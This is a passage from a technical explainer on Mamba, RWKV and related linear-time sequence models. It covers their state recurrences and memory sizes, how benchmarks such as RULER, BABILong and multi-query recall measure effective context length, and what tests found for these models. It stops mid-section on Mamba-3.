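# Effective and Nominal Context Length in Mamba, RWKV and Other Linear-Time Sequence Models

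## What does it mean for a model to have no fixed context limit?

Mamba, RWKV and linear attention are language model designs that store what they keep from earlier text in a fixed-size array of numbers, called the state. The more common design, the Transformer, stores a record of every token it has read (a token is a word or a piece of one), so its memory use and its computation per token grow with the text. A model with a fixed-size state uses the same time and memory on the millionth token as on the tenth. It can therefore read text of any length, and in that sense it has no context limit. But it may not be able to use all of a long text, and many of these models get much worse soon after the text exceeds the lengths used in training.

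### Attention and its cache

A language model writes by predicting the next token from the tokens before it, which make up its context. In a Transformer, the layers that look back at the context use attention. From each token such a layer computes three vectors: a key, which works like a label, a value, which is the content filed under that label, and a query, which is a request for content. At token t the layer compares the query qₜ with the key of every token so far, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one (the softmax function), and returns the weighted average of the values:

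oₜ = Σᵢ exp(kᵢᵀqₜ) vᵢ / Σⱼ exp(kⱼᵀqₜ)

Attention uses all the earlier keys and values for each new query, so the model keeps them in memory in a key-value cache. Doubling the length of the text doubles both the size of the cache and the work for each new token. In training, the attention layer compares every position with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which introduced the architecture of that name, attributes both the strength and the inefficiency of attention to the fact that it does not compress the context at all.

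### One recurrence, many models

What forces the layer to keep a cache is the exponential. It ties every key to every query, so the layer cannot add anything up until the query arrives. Linear attention drops it and uses the plain product kᵢᵀqₜ as the weight. The sum then rearranges:

Σᵢ (qₜᵀkᵢ) vᵢᵀ = qₜᵀ (Σᵢ kᵢvᵢᵀ)

The part in brackets does not involve the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, and discard each key and value once their product is added. The product kₜvₜᵀ is a small table with a row for each entry of the key and a column for each entry of the value. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give this derivation in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*. They also note that the denominator can make the computation numerically unstable and that recent versions leave it out.

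Linear attention is one case of a more general form. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, write it as two equations:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The state h starts at zero. At each token, Aₜ determines what is kept from the old state, Bₜ determines where in the state the new input xₜ goes, and Cₜ reads the output yₜ from the state. Earlier text can affect the output only through hₜ. For linear attention, A is the identity matrix I (the whole old state is kept), B is the key, x is the value and C is the query. Most of the other architectures differ from linear attention in how they choose A, B and C and how they compute them from the input. The table puts the main ones into this notation, following the comparisons in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) and *The Evolution of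 Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Aₜ: what survives of the old state | Bₜ: where the new value goes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | I | kₜ |
| RWKV-5 | Diag(α), one constant per channel | kₜ |
| RWKV-6 | Diag(αₜ), one factor per channel, computed from the input | kₜ |
| Mamba | exp(ΔₜA), a separate factor for every value in the state | ΔₜBₜ |
| Mamba-2 | αₜI, one factor per head | ΔₜBₜ |
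| DeltaNet | I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ | βₜkₜ |
| Gated DeltaNet | αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) | βₜkₜ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) | βₜkₜ |
| RWKV-7 | Diag(αₜ) − (aₜ⊙κₜ)κₜᵀ | kₜ |

A head is one of several parallel units in a layer, each with its own part of the state. Diag(α) is a matrix that scales each row of the state by its own number, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In every row of the table, C is used as the query, though the RWKV models add extra terms when they read the state.

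### Decay and the step size

Plain linear attention never removes anything. As Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, old content only becomes a smaller share of a growing sum, and the layer eventually has to mix values together and returns less accurate results. This happens because keys with d entries can point in at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so after more than d tokens some keys must overlap, and retrieving one value also brings back parts of others.

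The simplest remedy is to shrink the old state a little at each token by multiplying it by a retention factor α between 0 and 1. Because the factor applies at every step, small differences in α have large effects. At α = 0.99, a token keeps about 37 percent of its original weight after 100 further tokens and practically none after 1,000. At α = 0.9999, it keeps about 90 percent after 1,000 tokens and about 37 percent after 10,000.

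RWKV-5 learns its factors in training and then applies the same ones to every text. RWKV-6 and both Mambas compute them from the input, so that a model can hold on to its state through one passage and clear it at the next. In Mamba the factor comes from a quantity called the step size, Δ. The name goes back to the origin of these models in the mathematics of continuous signals, where Δ is the time between two samples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, give the Mamba-2 version:

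Δₜ = softplus(W uₜ + b)

αₜ = exp(−Δₜ exp(A))

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

The layer's input is uₜ, while W, b and A are parameters set by training. Softplus is a smooth function that keeps Δ positive. Δ controls both how much the state decays and how strongly the new token is written. If exp(A) = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the head keeps 99 percent of its state and writes the new token with a weight of 0.01, so it mostly ignores the token. With Δ = 3, it keeps 5 percent and writes with a weight of 3, so it effectively starts over from the current token. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with one state value per channel, the update becomes hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ, where gₜ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same gate that older recurrent networks had used for years.

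Mamba-2 gave up some of this flexibility by using a single αₜ for each head's whole state, whereas Mamba can decay each value in the state at its own rate. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, accepted a slight loss of expressive power because the simpler form runs well on the matrix-multiplication units of modern chips. This efficiency made room for states at least eight times as large.

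### The delta rule

Decay fades everything that shares the same decay factor. If a text gives the location of Maya's notebook yesterday and then its location today, a head can fade the old location only by also fading unrelated information. Peng and colleagues call decay "a blunt tool" for this reason. DeltaNet makes more targeted edits to the state of linear attention by applying the delta rule, an error-correction rule from 1960.

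Yang and colleagues describe the DeltaNet update as a replacement. The layer looks up the old value under the current key, v_old = Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ, and blends it with the incoming value to get v_new = βₜvₜ + (1 − βₜ)v_old, where the writing strength βₜ is between 0 and 1. It then subtracts the old value from the state and writes the blend in its place. If 10 is stored under a key of length one and the text now supplies a 4 under the same key, plain linear attention would add the two, and a later lookup would return 14. DeltaNet would return 7 at β = 0.5 and 4 at β = 1. Values stored under perpendicular keys don't change. The full update is Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ, as in the DeltaNet row of the table.

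Later designs combine this edit with decay. Gated DeltaNet adds one retention factor per head. Kimi Delta Attention, introduced by Zhang, Lin and colleagues in *Kimi Linear* (2025), has one per key channel, so a head can preserve some features of its memory while quickly dropping others. If all those factors are equal, the update reduces to Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows. RWKV-7 also uses separate keys for removing and writing, and a vector, aₜ, instead of the single β, so that the share it replaces can differ between channels.

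### How large the state is

These rules all change what the state contains but not its size. Chen and colleagues calculate that size for Mamba-2 from the standard settings. Each head stores a table of 128 by 64 values, and a layer of width d has 2d/64 heads, for a total of 256d values. An ordinary attention layer of the same width stores a key and a value of d numbers each, or 2d numbers per token. The Mamba-2 layer therefore holds as many numbers as an attention layer's cache of 128 tokens.

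At a width of 1,024 that is 262,144 numbers, whatever the length of the text. The attention layer passes this figure at its 129th token, and after 100,000 tokens its cache is some 780 times as large. A Mamba-2 model usually has about twice as many layers as a Transformer of similar size, so for whole models the break-even point is nearer 256 tokens. The original Mamba has a state one eighth as large, equal to 16 tokens of cache per layer. RWKV-7 uses tables of 64 by 64, which comes to 64d values per layer, or 32 tokens. (Mamba layers also keep their last few inputs for a short local filter, but that store is small and fixed too.)

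The comparison somewhat overstates how much memory attention uses, since many current Transformers let several heads share keys and values and so store less per token. *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) reports 20 megabytes for a Mamba-2 model at any length and 4 kilobytes per token for a Llama-3-style Transformer with its cache cut tenfold. Even this reduced cache becomes larger than the Mamba-2 state at around 5,000 tokens. Hybrid models mix recurrent layers with some attention layers, so part of their memory is fixed and part grows with length.

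After 100,000 tokens, a Mamba-2 layer has to represent the whole sequence in the space that attention would use for 128 tokens. The number of values in a state does not by itself determine how much information it can store.

### Why the equations contain no limit

A Transformer can run out of cache memory or positions. Its attention formula gives the same sum if the earlier tokens are shuffled, so the model needs an extra signal for word order. Early Transformers often took this signal from a learned table with one row per position, and a table of 2,048 rows has no entry for token 2,049. Newer ones mostly compute the signal from a formula, so they too can run past their training length, although Chen and colleagues note that their performance drops severely there.

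The recurrence has no cache to fill, and it needs no position table. The subscript t only labels the step; nothing in the update depends on its value. In a model with decay, order comes from the updates themselves. Unroll the Mamba-2 recurrence, and the weight of token i in the output at token t is

(CₜBᵢ) × αᵢ₊₁ × αᵢ₊₂ × … × αₜ

with the write strength Δᵢ folded into Bᵢ. The term in brackets measures how well the request matches the stored content, and every token in between contributes one more factor. Dao and Gu regard this product as a replacement for the Transformer's position signal, one that depends on the text as well as on distance.

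The state also does not have to grow without bound. If each step keeps at most a fraction α < 1 of the state and adds at most an amount b, the total can never exceed b/(1 − α). Even so, Mamba-2 did not degrade gently on long inputs when Chen and colleagues tested it, although they had expected it to remember some number of recent tokens well and older ones less and less. The equations guarantee that the computation can continue, but not that the rest of the network, whose weights come from training on much shorter inputs, can use the states that arise later on.

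### Three lengths and two failures

A model's nominal context length is the input length that it can process or that its developer advertises. A purely recurrent model has no built-in limit on this length.

The training length is the length of the longest sequence in a given stage of training. Training normally cuts text into segments and starts each one from a zero state, so a model with a training length of 2,048 tokens has never carried a state past 2,048 tokens during training. Published figures for this length sometimes differ. For the official Mamba-2 models, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give 2,048 tokens, and Chen and colleagues give 8K.

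The effective context length is the longest input at which the model still passes a stated test at a stated threshold. Chen and colleagues, for example, looked for the longest context from which a model could return a five-digit passkey with more than 95 percent accuracy. The same model can have a different effective length under a different test or threshold. None of these lengths has to match the nominal length, even for Transformers. Tan and colleagues point out that a longer nominal window does not by itself ensure that a model uses distant evidence reliably.

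Recurrent models fall short of their nominal length in two ways. The first is collapse, in which prediction worsens sharply somewhere past the training length and the model loses even recent tokens. When Chen and colleagues gave Mamba-2 more than 16K tokens, it could no longer return a passkey it had just read. The second is recall loss, in which ordinary prediction stays good but the model cannot retrieve distant facts. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured this weakness at lengths well within the training length, in models that predicted most tokens about as well as a Transformer.

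## How is effective context length measured?

Some tests of effective context length ask much more of a model than others. "This model handles a million tokens" can mean any of the following, and each claim needs stronger evidence than the one above it:

1. The model runs on an input of that length.
2. It still predicts ordinary text as well as it did within its training length.
3. It can return one fact planted anywhere in the input.
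4. It can recall many facts from the input.
5. It can answer questions that depend on information spread across the whole input.

A recurrent model meets claim 1 by design. The other claims are only in rough order, because researchers can train a small model to pass a hard test that much larger models fail.

### Prediction at each position

The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and for a text of n tokens

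perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | all earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. A single average over a document mixes early and late tokens, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compute position-wise perplexity, which averages over many texts at each position t separately:

perplexity(t) = exp(E[−log q(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁)])

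Here q is the model's probability and E is the average over texts. The curve normally falls at first, because more context helps, and then levels off. If the model collapses, the curve turns upward somewhere past the training length.

Their definition of length generalization uses this curve's lowest value within the training length, p\*, and the position t\* where it occurs. The model length-generalizes up to position T if the curve stays at or below p\* everywhere from t\* to T. Read literally, this is very strict. Because p\* is the minimum, any small rise between t\* and the end of the training length breaks the rule, so measured curves need some tolerance for noise. The definition also compares a model only with itself, so a weak model with a flat curve can satisfy it.

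The way the evaluator feeds in the text limits how much context a score can test. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) uses the common sliding-window method, in which the model predicts each token from only the previous K tokens. Even on a million-token book, the model never has more than K tokens of context, so a good score is not evidence that it can handle longer contexts. To test a recurrent model for collapse, the evaluator must carry the state forward from the beginning of the text without resetting it.

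Perplexity is good at detecting collapse. In Transformer experiments, *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity rose sharply once the context was too long for the model to handle. Within the usable range, however, perplexity was less sensitive than a retrieval task to declines in how well a model used its context, and the two measures ranked the models differently.

### Why a forgetful model can predict well

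A model that used only its last 4,000 tokens would keep a good perplexity even on a million-token input, because it would always be working at a familiar length. But it would fail to find any needle planted more than 4,000 tokens back. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argues that in real models, too, low perplexity on very long inputs may reflect only a grasp of local information.

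The two results can differ so much because few tokens depend on distant text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, measured this by predicting each token twice, once from the full context and once from only the most recent part:

difference = log P(token | full context) − log P(token | recent context)

In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10 percent of tokens had a difference above 2, meaning the full context made them at least 7.4 times as likely. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied a similar test to 10,000 documents from the same collection, most of them 32,768 tokens long, with 4,096 tokens as the recent context. Only 1.42 percent of tokens counted as long-context tokens. If a model that lost the earlier context made each of those tokens 7.4 times less likely and predicted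 everything else equally well, its perplexity would rise by only about 3 percent.

Fang and colleagues therefore proposed LongPPL, which computes perplexity only on tokens that the model predicts much better with the full context, and reasonably well in absolute terms. Across a set of models, ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with scores on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, while LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 (lower perplexity went with higher scores). *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that LongPPL was often unstable, with occasional extreme spikes, on texts with fewer than ten qualifying tokens, and excluded those texts.

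*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) concludes that LongPPL and related work have restored perplexity as an effective indicator. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) question this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They prove that if a Transformer can copy ever longer prefixes of one string correctly and with full confidence, it must copy some other strings wrongly even as its perplexity on them approaches the best possible value. They tested this on Gemma 3 4B with a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the two perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed.

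The proof covers only Transformers, but the averaging problem affects any model because it follows from simple arithmetic. If a model assigns a probability of 0.001 to one crucial token in 10,000 that it should have predicted with certainty, perplexity rises by about 0.07 percent. Veličković and colleagues accept that LongPPL would largely avoid this problem, since it averages over far fewer tokens. Their remaining objection is that perplexity rewards well-calibrated confidence as well as correctness, so a model with fewer right answers can still score better.

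### Effective Remembrance

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also propose a more direct check on whether early text affects a model's predictions. Effective Remembrance compares the prediction after position T when the model has read everything with its prediction when it starts from position t:

EffRem_T(t) = d(q(· | x₀, …, x_T), q(· | xₜ, …, x_T))

For a recurrent model, the second run begins at token t with a zero state. The distance d is normally the total variation between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

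d(q, q′) = ½ Σₓ |q(x) − q′(x)|

If the full context gives "office" a probability of 0.7 and "kitchen" 0.3, and the shortened context gives each 0.5, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A distance of 0 means that removing the tokens before t did not change the prediction, and 1 is the largest possible change. In ordinary text, one would expect the distance to be near 0 when t is far back and to rise toward 1 as t approaches T, leaving little context.

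The imaginary model with a 4,000-token memory would score exactly 0 for every t outside its window, so this measure detects a memory limit that perplexity doesn't reveal. But the formula doesn't include the correct next token, so a high value for distant text can mean either that the model has recalled something useful or that old content is interfering with its handling of recent tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that interference is the cause in models whose perplexity also gets worse at those lengths. A low value is also ambiguous, because most passages don't require information from far back.

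### One planted fact

In needle retrieval, the evaluator puts a fact in a long filler text, asks the model for it at the end, and repeats the test with different text lengths and positions of the fact. In the passkey version, the fact is a number and the filler is a few sentences repeated many times ("The grass is green. The sky is blue."). The needle-in-a-haystack version usually uses essays as filler. Unlike perplexity, these tests directly check whether distant information is still available to the model, and they can show where in the text the model loses it.

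Passkey and needle-in-a-haystack tests are also easy. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) reports 100 percent passkey accuracy at every tested length and position, up to 4 million tokens. Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) note in *BABILong* that new long-context models often get perfect scores. They add that the original haystack test used the same single needle at every length and position, and that another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. One needle takes up little of a fixed-size state, because a number stands out among repeated sentences and the model can drop nearly everything else.

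The test's wording can also make it easier. If the needle gives "the special magic number for long-context" and the question repeats that phrase, the model only has to match the words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) extends the needle test beyond such literal matches for this reason. Passing the standard test is good evidence that a model has not collapsed at that length, but weak evidence about how much it remembers.

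### RULER

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built a harder benchmark that became a standard way to assign effective lengths. It has 13 tasks, all generated automatically so that testers can choose the length:

| Type | Tasks | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle | 3 | A number from repeated sentences; a number from essays; a 32-digit identifier from essays |
| Needle among decoys | 3 | The right value among three decoys in essays, or from a text made up entirely of decoys (numbers in one task, identifiers in another) |
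| Several values | 1 | All four values given for one key |
| Several queries | 1 | The values of four different keys |
| Variable tracking | 1 | Five variable names linked by a chain of assignments such as X2 = X1 |
| Word counting | 2 | The ten words that appear 30 times each when the others appear three times; the three most frequent words in a coded text |
| Question answering | 2 | An answer whose source paragraphs lie among irrelevant ones |

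Yi-34B was almost perfect on the standard needle tests but did much worse on the extra tasks. At 256K tokens, its score fell by about 40 points when decoys filled the whole text, and by about 15 points when it was asked for eight values instead of one. On a word-counting task at 128K, it copied more than 80 percent of its output from the worked example in the prompt.

Hsieh and colleagues generate 500 examples of each of 13 tasks at 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens. They check whether the required answers appear in the output and average the task scores at each length. A model's effective length is the longest of these lengths at which its average exceeds 85.6 percent. This threshold is the score of Llama2-7B, a small Transformer with a 4K context window, at 4K. All 17 models in the main comparison had claimed context lengths of at least 32K, but only about half exceeded the threshold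 at 32K.

The rows below come from the 2024 results. The models are outdated, but their scores show how the rule works. The last column is recalculated from the same scores with a relative rule, under which a model passes if it keeps at least 85 percent of its own 4K score.

| Model | Claimed | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | RULER's rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128K | at least 128K |
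| GradientAI Llama3 70B | 1M | 95.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 16K | 64K |
| Phi3-medium 14B | 128K | 93.3 | 91.1 | 86.8 | 78.6 | 46.1 | 32K | 32K |
| LWM 7B | 1M | 82.3 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | under 4K | 16K |

GradientAI's model and LWM both have a claimed context length of a million tokens. GradientAI's model is rated at 16K because it missed the 85.6 percent threshold at 32K by 0.2 points. The tested lengths double each time, so this small miss halved its rating. LWM is rated below 4K because it never reaches the threshold, although its score drops only 17 points between 4K and 128K, while Phi3-medium's drops 47. LWM scores well above Phi3-medium at 128K, but Phi3-medium has a much longer effective length.

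An absolute threshold is useful to someone who needs a model to be good enough at a given length, but it is a poor measure of how length affects a weak model. This is a particular problem for recurrent models, since the RWKV and Mamba models that Hsieh and colleagues tested scored far below Llama2-7B even at 4K.

### Criticism of RULER

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, argue that scores like RULER's mix up long-context ability with general ability. When they ranked four of the RULER models by average score at longer lengths, the order was the same as at 4K. Their alternative, LongScore, is the relative change from a model's short-text score:

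LongScore at length l = (score at l − short-text score) / short-text score

At 128K, LWM gets −21 percent and Phi3-medium about −50 percent, and LWM moves ahead in the average over all lengths. Yang, Jin and colleagues also built a benchmark from real articles, with eight tasks of adjustable length, and removed questions that a model could answer without the text. Qwen2.5-14B had a higher average on this benchmark than Llama3.1-8B between 8K and 128K (40.7 against 36.3), but it lost 31 percent of its short-text score, while Llama lost 17 percent. They acknowledge that LongScore fluctuates a lot when a model can barely do the task on short texts.

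Hsieh and colleagues list several limits of RULER. It gives one number per length and doesn't show where in the text a model fails. They hadn't verified that tasks such as variable tracking predict performance on realistic work, and they did little testing of how prompt wording affects results. How the test is run can also distort a score. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) truncated inputs to fit models with short windows, and notes that such a model may still succeed if the needle is in the part that remains. A score listed under 32K may therefore come from a model that read much less.

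RULER is also largely saturated for frontier models, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). It can still distinguish between smaller models, including most of the recurrent ones.

### Recalling many facts

Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) tests memory for many facts in its simplest form. The input lists pairs of a key and a value, such as A 4, B 7, C 1, and later repeats some of the keys. After each repeated key, the model must give the value paired with it. *Zoology* (2023) introduced the task to explain why some attention-free models, including RWKV, could solve an older single-query version almost perfectly but were worse than attention-based models at recalling earlier associations in real text. Real text often requires several such recalls at different points, and MQAR reproduces this.

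Researchers normally run MQAR on small models trained from scratch on the task. *Memory by Design* (2026) trains models with two sequence-mixing layers on sequences of 64 to 256 tokens, containing 4 to 64 key-value pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto use 8,192 different tokens, half as keys and half as values, and set each sequence's length in tokens to six times the number of pairs. Their standard linear-attention models have a state of 1,024 numbers. Because keys and values are paired at random, the model can't learn the answers in training and has to hold them in its state.

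Researchers can raise the number of pairs or shrink the state to see when a design starts to lose associations. Full attention gets perfect scores in every standard configuration, according to *Rodimus* (2024), so the test is mainly useful for comparing recurrent models. Its inputs are only a few hundred tokens long, so a high score doesn't establish the effective context length of a large pretrained model. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the state is too small, because the model may not have trained for long enough. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, models with decay learned the task more slowly than those without it but gradually approached their performance, so stopping the training early would have made the memory of models with decay look worse than it was.

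### Reasoning over scattered facts

BABILong tests whether models can use facts as well as find them. Kuratov and colleagues took 20 simple reasoning tasks from an older benchmark, bAbI, and scattered their sentences through the text of books. A task might include "Mary got the milk there" and, much later, "Mary travelled to the hallway", followed by a question about where the milk is. The model has to find both sentences and take account of their order. Other tasks involve counting, lists or deduction. The benchmark comes with inputs of up to 10 million tokens, and Kuratov and colleagues tested some models on 50 million.

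They count accuracy above 85 percent as satisfactory and below 30 percent as complete failure, but say other uses may need other cut-offs. With one relevant fact, most of the models they tested in 2024 were satisfactory only up to about 4K tokens, while the best, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Qwen-2.5 model, reached 64K. With two relevant facts, no model was satisfactory once the book text was added. They conclude from results like these that popular models effectively used only 10 to 20 percent of their context.

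Length explains only part of the failures. Of 34 models, 11 couldn't reach 85 percent on any of the first three tasks even with no book text, so measuring the effect of length requires comparing a model's BABILong score with its score on the bare facts. BABILong seems to depend less on general ability than RULER. Kuratov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between RULER scores averaged over lengths up to 128K and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with short questions. The same correlation for BABILong was 0.44.

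Kuratov and colleagues found that a Mamba model with only 130 million parameters, once fine-tuned on the task, did better than far larger models that had not been fine-tuned on it. They point out that the facts use a small set of names and objects, so a fine-tuned model can quickly learn which words separate facts from filler. The result shows that a small recurrent state can keep the right facts when the model has been trained on what to look for. In ordinary use, the question often comes after the text, so the model has to select what to keep before it processes the question.

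Many BABILong questions need only one to three facts, so they don't require a model to use the whole input. OOLONG-synth, a newer benchmark, comes closer to requiring this. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes it as a test that joins items from ten classification datasets into long documents. Its questions have answers that aggregate over those items, so finding a few relevant sentences is not enough. Frontier models have not yet saturated the benchmark.

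## What has been claimed for Mamba and RWKV, and what have tests found?

Mamba's developers, Gu and Dao, write in the abstract of the Mamba paper that "its performance improves on real data up to million-length sequences". They supported this claim with experiments, but none of the million-step ones used ordinary text. The website of RWKV, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, lists "infinite ctxlen" (context length) among the model's features. This claim describes the model's design and is presented without a test.

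### Mamba at a million steps

Gu and Dao reached a million steps in three settings: an artificial recall task, human DNA and piano recordings.

In the artificial task, called induction heads, if "Harry Potter" has appeared once in a sequence, the model should predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 16, and tested it on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576 tokens. It solved the task perfectly at the longest length, about 4,000 times its training length. No other design they tried worked beyond twice the training length, although they lacked the memory to test attention models past 16,384 tokens.

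This is real length generalization, but the task requires very little memory because the model has to keep only one association and can ignore everything else. Mamba can ignore the irrelevant tokens by using a step size close to zero on them. To keep 90 percent of a value over a million tokens, the retention factor must average about 0.9999999. A small model can learn such an extreme setting when it trains on only one task and the irrelevant tokens are always easy to recognize. A language model reading a novel has no such clear rule for what to ignore.

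For the DNA experiment, Gu and Dao trained small models of about 1.4 million parameters on the human genome, with each DNA letter as a token. They trained at six lengths, from 1,024 to 1,048,576 tokens, and Mamba's perplexity improved as the length increased. HyenaDNA, an earlier model that processes the sequence with a fixed filter, got worse. Gu and Dao argue that a fixed filter has to add up everything in a long and noisy sequence, while Mamba can skip parts of it. The piano recordings had 16,000 samples per second, so a one-minute clip was 960,000 steps long. Prediction again improved with longer training sequences, and Mamba's lead over an older recurrent model, SaShiMi, widened.

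These two experiments increased the training length along with the context. They are good evidence that Mamba can learn from very long sequences, but they don't test whether a model trained on short sequences keeps working on long ones. They also measure only prediction, not retrieval.

Gu and Dao used sequences of 2,048 tokens to train the Mamba language models that they compared with other published models, and they made the comparison on standard benchmarks with short inputs. They also name the basic weakness of recurrent models, which store context in a state and whose effectiveness is "limited by how well this state has compressed the context".

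### RWKV's "infinite" context

The RWKV website lists infinite context alongside linear time and constant memory. All three follow from the recurrence, so the claim means only that the model will run on an input of any length. The RWKV wiki and code repository put "infinite" in quotation marks.

The project also offers a training program, "infctx trainer", which it describes as a way to train on contexts "to 10k and beyond". The developers evidently expected the usable length to depend on training, since there would be little need for such a program if a model could use any length it can run on.

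### Early results on RULER

In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues ran RULER on RWKV-5 and Mamba-2.8B. Both did much worse when inputs grew to 8K tokens, and both scored far below Llama2-7B at lengths up to 4K. Llama2 is a useful comparison only up to 4K because it does poorly beyond its 4K context window.

An average over 13 tasks doesn't show what went wrong. RWKV's evaluation page gives scores on each task for RWKV-6, two sizes of Mamba and Llama2-7B, all labelled 4K. The table shows percentages for three of these models, with the average of all 13 tasks in the last row.

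| Task | RWKV-6 7B | Mamba 2.8B | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in repeated sentences | 100 | 100 | 97.6 |
| Number in essays | 98.7 | 19 | 100 |
| 32-digit identifier in essays | 95 | 1 | 96.8 |
| Right value among a few decoys | 48.3 | 7 | 100 |
| Text made up of decoys, numbers | 7.7 | 0 | 84.4 |
| Text made up of decoys, identifiers | 1.3 | 1 | 60 |
| Four values for one key | 80.4 | 0.8 | 94 |
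| Values of four keys | 83.7 | 1.3 | 96.7 |
| Variable tracking | 7.5 | 45 | 63.1 |
| Common words | 38.6 | 2 | 73.0 |
| Frequent words | 78.3 | 53 | 78.8 |
| Question answering (mean of two) | 41 | 20.5 | 50.6 |
| Average | 55.5 | 20.8 | 80.4 |

Judging by the names of its published versions, RWKV-6 was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so this test stayed within its training length. The model found a single fact in essays almost every time, which rules out collapse. But its score fell to 48 percent with a few decoys and to 8 percent or less when decoys filled the whole text, which is recall loss. An essay contains little else that looks like a key-value pair, so a model can pick out the one that matters. When the whole text consists of such pairs, the model has to store them all because the question could be about any of them.

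Mamba succeeded only when the filler was a few repeated sentences. It was at a disadvantage, because it has less than half as many parameters as the other two models and 4K is already twice the training length that Gu and Dao used. But size doesn't fully explain the result, since the 3-billion-parameter RWKV-6 scored 88 and 79 percent on the two essay tasks, where Mamba scored 19 and 1. The two models differ in both training data and design, and we can't tell from the scores which mattered more.

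RWKV-6 looks better on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. On the same RWKV page, the 7B model beat Llama2-7B in all six categories, including single-document question answering, where it scored 36.8 to Llama2's 21.7. But LongBench inputs average about 8K tokens, twice Llama2's window. RWKV-6 did much worse at retrieval than ChatGLM3-6B, a Transformer with a 32K window. In one task, the model is given a summary and must pick which of 30 English paragraphs it describes. Llama2 scored 9.8 percent, RWKV-6 34.5 and ChatGLM3 99, while guessing would score about 3.

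### RWKV-7

Peng and colleagues pretrained RWKV-7 models on sequences of 4K tokens, then measured their loss (the logarithm of perplexity) at each position in passages of up to 32,768 tokens from the middle of books. The models trained on the Pile, a public dataset of 332 billion tokens, continued to benefit from long contexts, and did so more than earlier RWKV versions. Models with the same architecture trained on the project's own, much larger World dataset began to get worse after about 10K tokens.

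Peng and colleagues suspect that the larger models and dataset led to overfitting to particular context lengths. The comparison can't confirm this, because the Pile models started from scratch, while the World models started from converted RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 models that had already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Still, the result shows that an architecture doesn't have one fixed effective length, since the same equations worked well past 10K tokens after one course of training but not after another.

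In a passkey test, the World model with 1.5 billion parameters was perfect up to 19,600 tokens and got worse beyond 20,600. The 2.9-billion-parameter model was perfect up to 35,000 tokens, more than eight times its training length. Both models could still find a passkey at lengths where their predictions on books had already worsened, probably because the test's repetitive filler adds little new information to the state, unlike the text of a book. For ordinary documents, 35,000 tokens therefore probably overestimates the larger model's effective length.

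Peng and colleagues also tested recall of many facts by training two-layer RWKV-7 models on multi-query associative recall. With a state of 8,192 numbers, accuracy was above 99 percent for 16 key-value pairs in 256 tokens, 95 percent for 128 pairs in 1,024 tokens, and 73 percent for 256 pairs in 2,048 tokens. With a state eight times as large, accuracy stayed above 99 percent in every setting. RWKV-7 thus has the same kind of recall limit as its predecessors, and a larger state raises that limit.

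Input formatting also affects test results. RWKV-7 does worse when the input lacks a special marker that separates documents, and it may then be unable to remember the first token. A test that omits the marker could therefore underestimate the model's memory.

The project's evaluation page has no RULER or LongBench scores for RWKV-7. It lists newer versions with up to 13.3 billion parameters, and several have "ctx8192" in their names, which suggests the training length has doubled to 8K. The website still presents RWKV-7 as the current generation.

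### Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, changed the Mamba-2 recurrence in two main ways:

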